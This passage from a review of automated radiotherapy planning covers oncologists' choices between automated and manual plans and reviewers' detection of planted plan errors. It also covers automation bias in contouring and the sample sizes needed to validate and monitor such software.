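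In the simulation phase, seven oncologists compared automated plans with the manual plans that 50 patients had already received. In the deployment phase, nine oncologists made the same comparison for 50 patients who were about to start treatment. These patients received the plan the oncologist chose, once it had passed the usual quality checks. Bassett (2021), in *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?*, describes the review as blinded in both phases, so the oncologists did not know which plan was automated.

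The table combines figures from Bassett, Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, and UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which summarises a talk by Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team. The "better" plan is the one that complied more closely with clinical guidelines.

| Measure | Simulation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Automated plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Automated plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
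| Better plan chosen, whichever it was | 85% | 72% |
| Automated plan chosen when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

Over both phases, oncologists accepted 89% of the automated plans and chose 72%. Between the phases, acceptance fell by six percentage points, or about three patients in 50, while selection fell by 22 points. Treating each phase as 50 independent choices gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 39 points for the fall in selection, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

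In a quarter of the deployment cases, the oncologist considered the automated plan acceptable but chose the manual one. The simulation therefore predicted fairly well whether oncologists would approve automated plans in real treatment, but predicted poorly whether they would prefer them over manual ones.

Automation also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47. Berlin said hands-on planning fell from about 60 minutes to about 10, which accounts for less than one of the 71 hours saved. The rest must have come from shorter waits between steps, and a hospital with a different timetable might not save as much. McIntosh and Thomas Purdie, the study's senior author, receive royalties from RaySearch, which licensed the method.

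### How the choices moved

The numbers below are rough estimates based on the published percentages. They show what the oncologists did with the better and worse plans, per 100 patients.

| Better plan | Plan chosen | Simulation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Automated | 74 | 56 |
| Automated | Manual | 6 | 23 |
| Manual | Manual | 11 | 16 |
| Manual | Automated | 9 | 5 |

In the simulation, the oncologists leaned towards the automated plans, choosing them even in 9 of the 20 cases where the manual plan was better. In deployment, they chose the automated plan in only 5 of 21 such cases, but they also chose the manual plan in 23 of the 79 cases where the automated one was better. They had moved towards manual plans in general, including the worse ones. The rows for better manual plans are very approximate because they are based on only about ten real patients in each phase.

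### Brain tumours at the same hospital

Princess Margaret later ran a study in which every choice of plan was for a patient's actual treatment. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 61 adults and children who were to receive 54 Gy for a brain tumour. McIntosh and Purdie were also on this team.

Dosimetrists at the hospital usually offer the oncologist two manual plans, for example one favouring target coverage and one favouring sparing organs. So 55 patients had two manual plans and one automated plan, and six had one of each. The team removed the beam arrangements and optimiser settings, which could have revealed how each plan was made. The treating oncologist then judged the plans and chose one for the patient.

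The oncologists accepted 54 of 58 automated plans (93%) and 103 of 110 manual plans (94%). The paper's abstract swaps these two percentages. Automated plans made up 34.5% of the plans reviewed and 36.1% of those chosen (22 of 61). This share isn't directly comparable with the 61% in the prostate study, because most of these automated plans were reviewed alongside two other plans. Picking at random would have selected an automated plan for about 21 patients.

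With so few patients, the true selection rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%. The study also had no simulation phase, so it can't show whether oncologists would have chosen automated plans more often if their choice had not affected a patient's treatment. It shows that automated plans can compete with manual ones in real treatment, at least for the tumours the software was built for. Tsang and colleagues excluded tumours that extended outside the skull because the software could not plan them acceptably.

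The blinding was probably slightly imperfect. The oncologists correctly identified the automated plan in 28 of 58 cases, or 48% (the paper prints 51.7%), whereas guessing would have been right about 35% of the time. Tsang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.084, which appears to come from treating the guessing rate as a second sample with its own random error. Testing the 28 correct answers against a fixed guessing rate gives a p-value slightly below 0.05. If the oncologists could sometimes recognise the automated plans and still chose them as often as chance would predict, they can't have disliked them much.

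### Preferences when nothing is at stake

*Qualitative Blinded Clinical Assessment of Automated and Manual IMPT Plans* (Huiskes, Astreinidou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most one-sided result. In this retrospective test at HollandPTC, a Dutch proton centre, three oncologists compared automated and manual proton plans for 30 head and neck patients without knowing which was which.

The software, Erasmus-iCycle, optimises a ranked list of goals one at a time, starting with the most important. It turns each result into a limit before moving on, so a lower-priority goal can't undo a higher one. The team tuned the list on three other patients and then kept it fixed. All three oncologists accepted all 30 automated plans, while two manual plans were each rejected by one oncologist. The oncologists preferred the automated plan in 88 of the 90 comparisons and had no preference in the other two.

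These automated plans could not be used to treat patients because the software was not connected to a clinical planning system. The reviewers had as much time as they wanted, which is unusual in a busy clinic. In a few automated plans, they noticed dose passing through the sinuses or shoulders. Sinuses can fill or empty between sessions and change how far the protons travel, so an oncologist responsible for the patient might give dose through the sinuses more weight than the reviewers did.

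Physicians can still strongly prefer automated plans when treating real patients. Huiskes and colleagues cite a small prospective study in which treating physicians chose the automated plan for 97% of head and neck cases. The automated plans' advantage may have been less obvious in Toronto. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie said that when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to go back to the one that looked more like their earlier plans.

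Physicians can accept automated plans but prefer manual ones even when the plans won't be used to treat a patient. *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* reports that oncologists accepted 90–95% of the automated plans but slightly preferred the manual ones. One of the two oncologists in the lung study by Nemoto and colleagues did the same, both for tumours near the centre of the chest and for outer ones.

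### Why selection fell in Toronto

#### Different patients or different oncologists

Harder cases do not seem to explain the fall, because the automated plans were not noticeably worse in deployment. UHN describes the two groups of patients as similar, and Berlin reported that the automated plan was better in about 80% of cases in both phases.

The manual plans may have improved, however. The project timeline in *RadOnc & AI methods in the real-world* (Berlin, 2020) shows them moving from version 1.0 to version 2.0 for the prospective phase. If the planners had learned from the automated plans, the gap in quality could have narrowed even though the automated plan was still chosen over the manual one about as often.

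The change of reviewers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bassett reports that two of the nine oncologists in the deployment phase accounted for most of the preference for manual plans. Suppose all nine had equal numbers of patients, those two always chose the manual plan, and the other seven chose the automated plan 83% of the time, as in the simulation. Automated plans would then have been chosen about 65% of the time overall, close to the 61% that McIntosh and colleagues observed. If the two were not among the seven reviewers in the simulation, the fall could be mostly due to the change of reviewers. A fairer test would have the same oncologists choose in both phases and compare each one's choices between phases.

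#### Greater care

Oncologists may examine a plan more closely when a patient is going to receive it. This could explain the small fall in acceptance, since closer scrutiny should make them reject more plans of both kinds. It should also make them pick the better plan more often. However, they did so less often, in 72% of cases instead of 85%, so any extra care did not help them follow the guidelines.

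The oncologists may also have moved towards manual plans out of caution, even when those plans scored worse. An oncologist who has seen hundreds of patients do well on a certain style of plan may want a clear reason to depart from it, and a slightly better score may not be enough.

#### Knowledge of the patient

A treating oncologist may know something that the guidelines leave out. Neha Vapiwala, an oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved in the study, told Bassett that a plan might look perfect but conflict with the outcomes a physician had seen in similar patients. Some of the 23 choices per 100 patients that were counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

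If oncologists' knowledge of their own patients were the main cause, the effect would probably be spread across the oncologists. Its concentration in two of them suggests personal preference, unless those two happened to have unusual patients. The brain tumour study also counts against this explanation, because its oncologists knew their patients just as well and chose automated plans about as often as chance would predict. The explanation could still easily be correct for individual patients, but a study that records only the choice can't identify them. Asking oncologists to write down their reasons before they learn which plan was automated would help identify those patients.

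#### Distrust of machines

McIntosh and colleagues favour an explanation based on how physicians perceived the automated plans. Even in a blinded study, physicians can distrust automated plans if they think they can tell which ones are automated. Gormely (2021), in *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer*, reports that the team asked the physicians to guess which plan was automated, to check for bias. Berlin's 2020 slides show two unlabelled numbers, 0.78 and 0.74, next to a quotation from Alan Turing. If these are the shares of correct guesses, the physicians identified the automated plan about three quarters of the time.

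When an oncologist chose the worse plan, the team used the oncologist's guess about which plan was automated to decide whether the choice showed a preference for human or machine planning. But an oncologist may guess that a plan was automated because they dislike it. Randomly labelling plans as "manual" or "automated", sometimes falsely, would separate the effect of a plan's believed origin from dislike of the plan itself, although it would be hard to justify for real patients.

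Berlin calls the preference for human plans "automation bias", according to MDedge's *How AI is, or will soon be, relevant in radiation oncology* (2022). The term usually means the opposite, accepting a machine's output too readily.

People often take a contest in fully automated planning as further evidence of distrust. Physician's Weekly summarises the results, which Gooding and colleagues published in 2024. Contestants received planning scans and prescriptions for prostate and prostate-bed cancer, and had to produce deliverable plans without checking or editing them by hand. For 69% of the 13 entries, contestants said they had reviewed their results anyway.

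The contestants had good reason to check the software's work, although the summary attributes this to a lack of trust. Judged on contours that experts had agreed on, the best entry met 81.8% of the minimum objectives and met all of them in only one of ten cases. Judged on the software's own contours, it met all of them in four. Contestants also wanted to do well, and no patient's treatment depended on the plans. It is sensible to check software with that record, and doing so is different from rejecting an automated plan that is better than the manual one.

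The explanation that best fits the Toronto results is that a few oncologists tended to prefer the kind of plan they were used to. Distrust of machines would have led to nearly the same choices, though, and the study can't show which was the cause. A clinic can overcome distrust by showing physicians good results, but if they dislike the style of the plans, it may have to change the software's priorities.

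### After the trial

Oncologists appear to have chosen automated plans more often again once the prostate software became routine. In his 2022 talk, Berlin said that about 80% of the plans chosen for more than 100 later patients were automated. UroToday's summary mentions two automated plans per patient. If oncologists were choosing among those two and one manual plan, they would have picked an automated plan 67% of the time by chance, so the recovery may be smaller than it looks.

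Still, the figure suggests that the reluctance was not permanent. According to UHN, the team spent about six months building the software and more than two years getting colleagues comfortable with it. *Clinicians hesitant to use AI, even in cases where algorithms are validated* (Fischer, 2021) adds that the team showed physicians how confident the system was that it suited each patient. Experience may have reduced distrust or made the automated style familiar.

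Most hospitals will not make two complete plans for every patient, since that would waste the time the software saves. They would learn more from how often staff replace or change the automated plan. *Rolling out RapidPlan* (van Gysen, O'Toole and colleagues, 2020) reports something close to this for the first seven months of knowledge-based planning at an Australian cancer centre. The software produced an acceptable plan for 87.2% of eligible patients, and the centre used those plans for treatment. But only 217 of the 496 patients scanned were eligible, meaning that a model existed for their type of treatment, so roughly 38% of all patients were treated with the software's plans.

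Cardenas's doubts about the value of such changes have some support. In *Manual plan refinement offers little to no improvement over knowledge-based automated plans*, Kaderka, Mundt and colleagues compared plans for 498 lung, prostate, and head and neck patients before and after planners refined them as they saw fit. The refinements made little difference to the dose measures. Harms's objection about what dose goals miss applies to this result too.

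Newer reports of routine use, such as the one from Stanford by Kovalchuk and colleagues, rarely count these changes.

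## Whether reviewers catch faulty automated plans

Every view of automated planning relies on someone noticing faulty plans. The case for using the RPA on prostate cancer, for example, depends on physicians noticing the plans that fail. Researchers have tested whether professionals notice faults by hiding errors in automated plans and asking them to review the plans. The reviewers caught most of the errors, but there were a few kinds that almost all of them missed.

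### Scoring what could go wrong

The researchers took many of these errors from risk assessments that used failure mode and effects analysis. In this method, a team lists each way a process could fail, along with the causes. The team scores each cause from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency, and detectability. A 10 for detectability means that staff would almost certainly miss it. The team then multiplies the three scores, for a maximum of 1,000, and ranks the risks by the result.

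In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the RPA's simplest cervical plans. The RPA finds the isocentre from three markers on the patient's skin, and other objects there, such as wires, can cause it to choose the wrong point. The team scored this failure 9 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, which multiply to 504, the highest result for any failure. It then estimated the effect of extra checks, including a second program that finds the markers in a different way and flags any disagreement.

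| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability, before and after extra checks | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other objects mislead the search for the isocentre | 9 | 7 | 8 → 5 | 504 → 315 |
| Software puts the beam edges in the wrong place | 7 | 10 | 6 → 4 | 420 → 280 |
| Physician does not review the plan thoroughly | 10 | 3 | 10 → 10 | 300 → 300 |
| Prescription stays at the default when the physician meant to change it | 9 | 4 | 7 → 7 | 252 → 252 |

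The extra checks didn't help with the two human errors. Software can't detect that a physician meant to change the prescription, and once a physician has approved a plan, colleagues can't easily tell how careful the review was.

The totals are rough. Kisling and colleagues based some occurrence scores on about 500 test scans, but only estimated how much each check would help. Multiplying the scores can also give very different dangers similar totals. A badly placed dose calculation point, which is common but only moderately serious, scored 240, almost as much as the wrong prescription.

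Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four language models to look for risks that earlier assessments of the RPA had missed. The models gave the 79 new suggestions an average total score of 110, while the human experts gave them an average of 36. The three risks that the experts scored highest all concerned responsibility: that staff would skip a manual check because they assumed the software had done it (360), that each person would leave the checking to a colleague (256), and that nobody would have the job of checking the contours (192).

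Two groups of RPA users in South Africa thought the way they divided duties made these failures unlikely. But they agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the RPA had already checked everything.

### What reviewers missed

Physicists miss many errors in ordinary plans too. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy*, cite one study in which physicists' reviews caught 67% of 113 errors. In another, physicists' reviews caught 63% of errors alone and 97% when combined with beam measurements and checks by physicians and therapists.

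Several imperfect checks can work well together if they are independent. If three people each catch 63% of errors, only about 5% should get past all three (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). If each person checks less carefully because the others will also check, many more could get through, so the high scores for the responsibility risks are probably justified.

#### The checklist

Nealon and colleagues tested whether a checklist would help physicists catch errors in automated plans. Eight MD Anderson physicists each reviewed ten RPA plans, five of which contained an error, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body. They caught 27 of 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and caught 35 of 40 (88%). The share of wrongly scaled doses they caught rose from 25% to 75%.

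Practice could explain some of this improvement, because everyone used the checklist second. The team therefore randomly assigned trainee physicists to work with or without a shorter list of 18 items. Trainees caught 70% of errors with the list and 53% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper also reports that trainees without the list caught 2.9 errors on average, which would be 58%.) Some trainees in the checklist group dropped out, which makes the comparison less reliable.

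Only one of the six trainees with the list, and none of the eight without it, noticed that the CTV coverage did not match the prescription.

#### Wrong doses and wrong margins

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether physics review catches mistakes that a user makes before the software starts. Five physicists reviewed 20 automated prostate plans. The written rules called for 60 Gy to the prostate and a PTV margin of 6 mm, except at the back, where it was 4 mm. For five of the patients, the researchers had entered 66 Gy, a margin of 3 mm on all sides, or both.

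According to the paper, the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never objected to a correct one. But the paper's text and table give different numbers of wrong prescriptions, and if the table is right, the physicists caught 70%.

Margins were much harder to judge. Two physicists never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. The physicist who objected to 14 of those rejected hardly fewer plans than someone objecting to all 20 would have. Even the most accurate of the three would be hard to rely on in a clinic, because if one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, that physicist would query about 38 of the 100 to find it.

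A plan's own coverage figures do not show that a margin is wrong, just as they do not show an omission from a target contour. When the team measured the faulty plans against the correct PTV, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target was 56.2 Gy, below the required 57.0 Gy. Some PTVs had "NonStandardMargin" in their names, but the physicists still did no better. Some false alarms arose because the physicists redrew the margins in a different planning system, which expands contours slightly differently.

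The physicists all worked at MD Anderson and did not have the form where the user had entered the margin. A clinic that compares the form with its written rules should catch more of these errors. The RPA's developers are now adding default margins for each clinic and a warning for anyone who changes them.

#### The wrong person for the check

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues hid errors in the three things staff must approve before the RPA makes a plan.

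| What they reviewed | Reviewers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription form, original layout | 4 trainee oncologists | 75% |
| Prescription form, new layout | 5 other trainee oncologists | 100% |
| Planning scan | 5 radiation therapists | 87% |
| Contours, final version of the test | 3 physicists | 0% |

The new form listed the left and right lymph nodes separately, a simple change that seems to have helped. One therapist pointed out every error aloud but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

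The physicists didn't notice that ten slices were missing from a target contour. They regarded contours as the physician's responsibility and treated approval as a step that moved the plan along. The groups were very small, but the result closely matches the concern that each person will leave the checking to a colleague.

#### Errors in real use

Tests with hidden errors measure how often reviewers miss a fault, not how often faults occur. Nealon and colleagues used only errors that had already happened at least once, but they do not report how often those errors happened. The South African users told Nair and colleagues that they had not encountered most of the failures on the list.

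Nealon and colleagues also cite a study of reported safety incidents by Weintraub and others, which found that automation can improve the work but requires more attention from staff. None of these findings gives the share of automated plans that reach a patient with a serious fault. To calculate that share, clinics would have to record whether software made the contours or plan in each incident, and how many automated plans they used in total.

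### Automation bias

Automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) is related to anchoring, in which people correct a starting point but stay too close to it. The physicists' results do not establish either, because nobody showed them the same faulty plans presented as a human planner's work. They might have missed the same wrong margins in manual plans.

The best direct evidence comes from a study of contours. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) asked 13 physicians at University Hospital Essen to correct bladder targets on scans from treatment sessions. The starting contours came from three computer methods, two of which used organ outlines drawn by AI. Each physician corrected contours from all three methods without knowing which method had produced them.

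The team focused on places where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the worse starting contour was still worse after correction. On average, 70% of the original error remained, so a contour that was 10 mm out would still be about 7 mm out. The best physician removed 57% of the error and the worst removed none. More experienced physicians did slightly better.

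The same physician drew different contours on the same scan depending on the starting point. This is good evidence of anchoring because blurry scans can't explain the difference, although they could explain why physicians left errors uncorrected. The effect on dose was smaller. With a 7 mm margin, the physicians' combined corrections left an underdosed area in one of the 13 places studied, compared with three of 13 with a 3 mm margin.

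Anchoring also affects organ contours. Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025), in *OSAIRIS*, planted errors in the output of an open-source contouring program. Clinicians removed 72% of the errors in head and neck patients and 81% in prostate patients. Anchoring seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

An older test found no clear bias. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, oncologists judged 96 structures that colleagues had contoured both by hand and by editing software output. They accepted only the edited version for eight structures and only the manual version for four. A sample this small could easily miss a modest bias, and the software's contours contained no deliberate errors.

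A fall in editing over time is weaker evidence. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) reports that the share of organs left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40% in 18 months, partly because the software was updated and staff stopped correcting harmless errors. In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, a pilot study at a cancer centre in Cyprus, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues showed radiographers how much they were editing. One radiographer edited far more over the next ten days, which suggests that they had edited less before partly out of habit, although people also work differently when they know someone is watching.

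These studies provide no direct evidence of automation bias with dose plans. They also did not test how well oncologists spot errors in an automated dose plan at final approval, although the case for the prostate software depends on that check.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists coped well with false alarms from AI, but warns that they may search a scan less thoroughly when the AI flags nothing. The equivalent danger in radiotherapy is that reviewers overlook diseased tissue that an automated contour leaves out.

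### Whether staff lose their skills

Reviewers may also find it harder to recognise a bad contour if they rarely draw contours themselves. King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) describes interviews with 32 oncologists, radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists at five English centres that use software to contour organs. Staff were overwhelmingly positive about the software. They found contouring tedious and felt that having software do the first draft left them more time for planning, research and patient care.

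The clinicians did not feel that the software had replaced their expertise. They still corrected the contours and remained responsible for the plan, and the software's basic mistakes convinced them that it needed skilled supervision. One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps."

Interviews can reveal whether staff feel less skilled, but not whether they have become less skilled. The answer may also differ for people who never spent years contouring by hand. In *Auto-Contouring in Residency*, a trainee who uses the software wonders whether they have become too reliant on it and whether they could identify every critical structure without it. A department could test for lost skill by asking staff to contour a few patients by hand each year and comparing the results with their earlier work.

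### Software that checks software

Computers are better suited than people to some of these checks, such as comparing a margin with the clinic's rule. Physicists already have plenty to check. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* reports that one American guide to the physicist's review before treatment lists 135 items.

Contours are harder to check automatically because there is no single correct number to compare them with. The RPA therefore contours most organs with two algorithms and compares the results. If each algorithm fails in 5% of patients and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.25% of patients.

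Someone still has to look at the scan when the main and checking algorithms disagree, because the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Oncologists who reviewed the RPA for Court and colleagues in 2024 found 74% of the main algorithm's parotid contours usable as-is, compared with 100% of the checking algorithm's. For the rectum, the figures were 85% for the main algorithm and 40% for the checking algorithm.

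Cross-checking targets, which the RPA does not do, would be harder. A second algorithm trained at another hospital might raise an alarm whenever the two hospitals' rules differed. One trained on the same patients as the main algorithm would follow the same rules but probably share its weaknesses.

Scans with metal artefacts show how this could happen. In a congress report from ESTRO (2025), a team describes a contouring network that drew the mouth less accurately in patients whose scans had these artefacts. The team suspected that the training data contained too few such scans. If so, a second network trained on the same data would have the same weakness.

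Suppose that each network still fails in 5% of patients, including all of the 4% who have metal artefacts. Both networks would then fail together in slightly more than 4% of patients, about sixteen times as often as if their failures were unrelated. If they made similar mistakes, comparing their results would not reveal the problem. Court and colleagues explain that the RPA's paired algorithms have different designs, but do not mention whether the algorithms were trained on different patients.

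### Automated plans as a check on people

Automated plans can also reveal weak manual ones. Lewis, Gwynne and colleagues (2026) made an automated plan for each of 108 patients in SCOPE 2, a British trial of treatment for oesophageal cancer, and compared it with the manual plan from the patient's own centre. They presented the work at that year's ESTRO congress as *Automated planning as a tool for radiotherapy trials quality assurance*.

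A high liver dose may be unavoidable if the tumour lies close to the liver, but an automated plan for the same patient should also have a high dose. Lewis and colleagues looked for doses where the gap between the two plans was unusually large for the trial. On average, a manual plan was worse than the automated one by an unusually large margin on 0.6 measures, and better by such a margin on 0.2. The worse results most often involved the liver (26 times), PTV coverage (12) and the lungs (11).

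Because this method compares each gap with the usual gap in the trial, it could miss a weakness that all the centres shared. An unusual dose may also have a good clinical reason, so someone has to ask the centre before calling the plan poor.

A prostate cancer trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, hypo-FLAME 3.0, uses software to check contours and plans as patients join. *Automated prospective quality assurance of tumor segmentation and treatment planning* (Surewaard, Bosschaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 134 patients from 11 centres. One program estimates the tumour's location from MRI, and another predicts how much extra dose a plan could safely give the tumour. After reviewing the software's reports, the trial team recommended redrawing the tumour for three patients and replanning treatment for ten. The team replied to outside centres within 12 working hours in about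 four fifths of cases.

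## What a tool should show before clinical use

Reviewers miss some faulty plans, so the number that reach patients also depends on how many the software produces. Suppose reviewers catch two thirds of them, roughly the share that MD Anderson's physicists caught without a checklist. About 7 faulty plans per 1,000 patients would then get past review if the software fails in 2% of patients, and 50 if it fails in 15%. A clinic therefore needs a good estimate of the failure rate before it treats anyone with the software's plans, and many published reviews are too small to provide one.

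### How many patients are enough

In the LaDose review, 14 of 15 automated plans (93%) were usable as-is. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99.8%, so the software's true failure rate could be almost one patient in three. Court and colleagues used 75 patients for each treatment site. With that many, 67 passes (89%) would give a narrower interval, from 80% to 95%.

Even a perfect score leaves a lot of doubt. If software fails in a share f of patients, the chance of seeing no failures in n patients is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

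f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten patients, f is 26%. The table gives the number of patients needed to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given limit.

| Failures seen | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 patients | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A study planned around the top row would be too small. Software with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 patients without a failure, so the study would usually reject a tool that deserved to pass. This is why ARCHERY, which was also designed to show a failure rate below 10%, had a planned sample of 330 patients per cancer.

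Adding reviewers does not make up for having too few patients. Stanford collected 50 ratings of automated plans, five for each of ten patients. If ratings of the same plan have a correlation of 0.5, five of them carry as much information as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ratings. All 50 then carry as much information as about 17 independent ratings.

### When the average hides a failing group

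In a hypothetical test on 200 patients, 20 of whom have metal implants, the software produces an acceptable plan for 176 of the 180 patients without implants and 10 of the 20 with them. It fails half the patients with implants, yet looks nearly ready for use because its overall pass rate is 93%, with an interval from about 89% to 96%. At a hospital where 30% of patients had implants, its pass rate would be only 83%.

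In its first round, the Michigan head and neck system produced plans that passed for 45 of 52 patients overall, but for only 3 of the 8 with tumours at rare sites. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 8 runs from 9% to 76%, so eight patients are too few to show whether most plans for rare sites would pass.

Recruiting every patient in turn is a slow way to test a tool on rare tumours. Nasal sinus tumours made up about 4% of that hospital's earlier plans, so a study would need to recruit about 700 patients to include 29 with these tumours. A study can instead recruit extra patients from the rare groups, report each group separately, and weight the results by the clinic's own mix of patients to get an overall rate. If a group has too few patients even for this approach, the clinic should keep planning their treatment by hand.

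The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) calls for a written "scope of use" of this kind, covering scan types, treatment protocols and patient groups, with exclusions such as artificial hips. It recommends testing on at least 20 local cases per protocol, including some with unusual anatomy, earlier surgery or metal. (The text describes the 20 cases as ideal, while a table in the same document lists them as mandatory.)

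Twenty cases are enough to show that software works with local scans and contouring rules, but too few to show that it is safe. Even if all 20 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and two thirds of such tests would miss a fault that affects one patient in 50. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that small tests can miss rare failures. It relies on clinicians to look at every contour in daily use, which is reasonable but leaves them to catch the rarest faults.

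### Fixing the rules before anyone scores

Someone who has seen the scores can nearly always find a rule that makes the software look good. In the LaDose review, 11 of the 15 delivered plans would have passed under a looser rule, instead of 1. Before scoring starts, a team should therefore publish the cut-off on the scale, the mandatory constraints, the rule for settling disagreements, and the patient groups it will report separately.

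A tool's evaluation should report the share of plans usable as-is separately from the share usable after minor edits. It should also report the editing time, because the second share means little without it.

A study with a single reviewer measures only agreement with that person. Reviewers should come from several clinics, including at least one that did not help build the tool, and the paper should report each reviewer's pass rate as well as the average. An average can hide a reviewer like the oncologist who passed 12% of the RPA's lymph node contours, whose view might be normal at another hospital.

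Manual plans belong in the same blinded review, because a pass rate is hard to interpret without them. In a Mayo Clinic study of head and neck organs, radiation oncologists revised both deep-learning and manual contours. They considered 90% of the deep-learning contours ready with minor revisions or none, compared with 53% of the manual ones. Without that comparison, 90% might look mediocre for a safety-critical task.

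Showing that automated plans are no worse than manual ones requires more patients than most studies have. Suppose each kind of plan truly passes 90% of the time, and a study aims to rule out a shortfall of 5 percentage points or more. If the two results for a patient are unrelated, one plan will pass and the other fail in 18% of patients, and the study needs about 565 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out that shortfall. If the same patients tend to be difficult for both kinds of plan, that share might be 10%, and about 315 patients would be enough. Comparing two plans for the same patient therefore usually requires fewer patients than comparing two separate groups.

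Some studies also ask reviewers to guess which contours a computer drew. If they are right about half the time, that suggests the contours look alike. This is a useful check on blinding but a poor measure of quality, because a contour can look as if a person drew it and still leave out a diseased node.

### Testing the whole chain

Separate pass rates for contours and plans do not show how often a patient gets both an acceptable contour set and an acceptable plan. If 90% of contour sets and 95% of plans are acceptable, and the failures are unrelated, 85.5% of patients get both. The plan figure may also be too high if the researchers tested planning only on clinicians' contours.

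The Royal College describes a thorough way to measure how those errors affect the dose. The team makes three plans for each patient: one from manual contours, one from unedited automated contours and one from edited automated contours. It then measures the dose within each set of contours under each plan, which gives nine results. The most important result is the dose within the manual contours under the plan made from unedited automated contours.

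This takes a lot of work. The college advises using more patients for it than for the geometric tests, because the effect of a given error depends on where the tumour is. It also advises departments to reconsider their PTV margins. A clinic that chose a 3 mm margin based on how much its own oncologists vary has no reason to think that 3 mm suits software with different errors.

### From local tests to real patients

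The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of local test. Acceptance testing uses the manufacturer's data to check that the installed product meets its specification. Commissioning then uses the hospital's own patients and staff to check that it meets the hospital's needs. A contouring tool could easily pass acceptance testing but fail commissioning, for example because it follows another country's rules for breast targets.

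The commissioning test should include patients from the hospital's different scanners, easy and difficult cases, and both experienced and new users. If the hospital has tuned the software on its own plans, the test must exclude the patients those plans were made for, because including them would make the result too optimistic. The tuned software must also repeat acceptance testing. A large change in its results on the manufacturer's data suggests that local practice differs a lot from the practice the software was originally trained on, and the hospital should find out why before going further.

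A small clinic may not have enough patients for any of this. The IAEA suggests borrowing test cases or results from similar hospitals, or using public datasets that match the local setting. These may be the only realistic options for the RPA's intended users. Hospitals could help by publishing their commissioning results in a form that others can pool.

After the retrospective tests, staff should plan and treat each new patient as usual while the software makes its own plan for comparison. This tests the software on the difficult scans, late changes and missing information that a curated test set leaves out. The stage has to be short because it duplicates some work, but about 60 consecutive patients without a serious failure would make a serious failure rate above 5% implausible.

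Physicians may judge plans differently once treatment depends on them, so the first months of clinical use need a separate study. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, describes DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage that covers safety and human factors. The review argues that radiotherapy studies should record how clinicians review and override the software's recommendations. Stanford's report on 1,000 patients would have been far more useful with that record.

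### Logging edits and re-testing

The log should hold the software's original output, the approved version, the reason for any important change and the time it took. Keeping the original file also preserves the record of which software version produced it. The Royal College warns that the version information can be lost when images move between systems, and then nobody can tell whether a rise in errors began with a software update.

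Both rises and falls in editing deserve attention. More editing may mean the software has become worse or the patients have changed. If editing falls and the likely cause is complacency, the IAEA advises retraining users.

Detecting a change from the log alone takes a long time. Suppose a clinic normally makes major edits to 5% of plans, and an update doubles that to 10%. If the clinic reviews plans in batches of 40 patients and investigates when five or more needed major edits, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of batches before the update, but detect the doubling in only 37% of batches after it. With batches of 200 and a threshold of 16, the chance of detection rises to about 86%, but five times as many patients will have had plans from the worse version by the end of a batch.

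A faster method is to keep a library of local scans and run each new version on them before it goes live. Because the scans are the same, any difference in the results comes from the software. The Royal College recommends doing this at least once a year and whenever the imaging system changes, and adding cases to the library over time. Even an unchanged model can behave differently after a change of hardware or memory.

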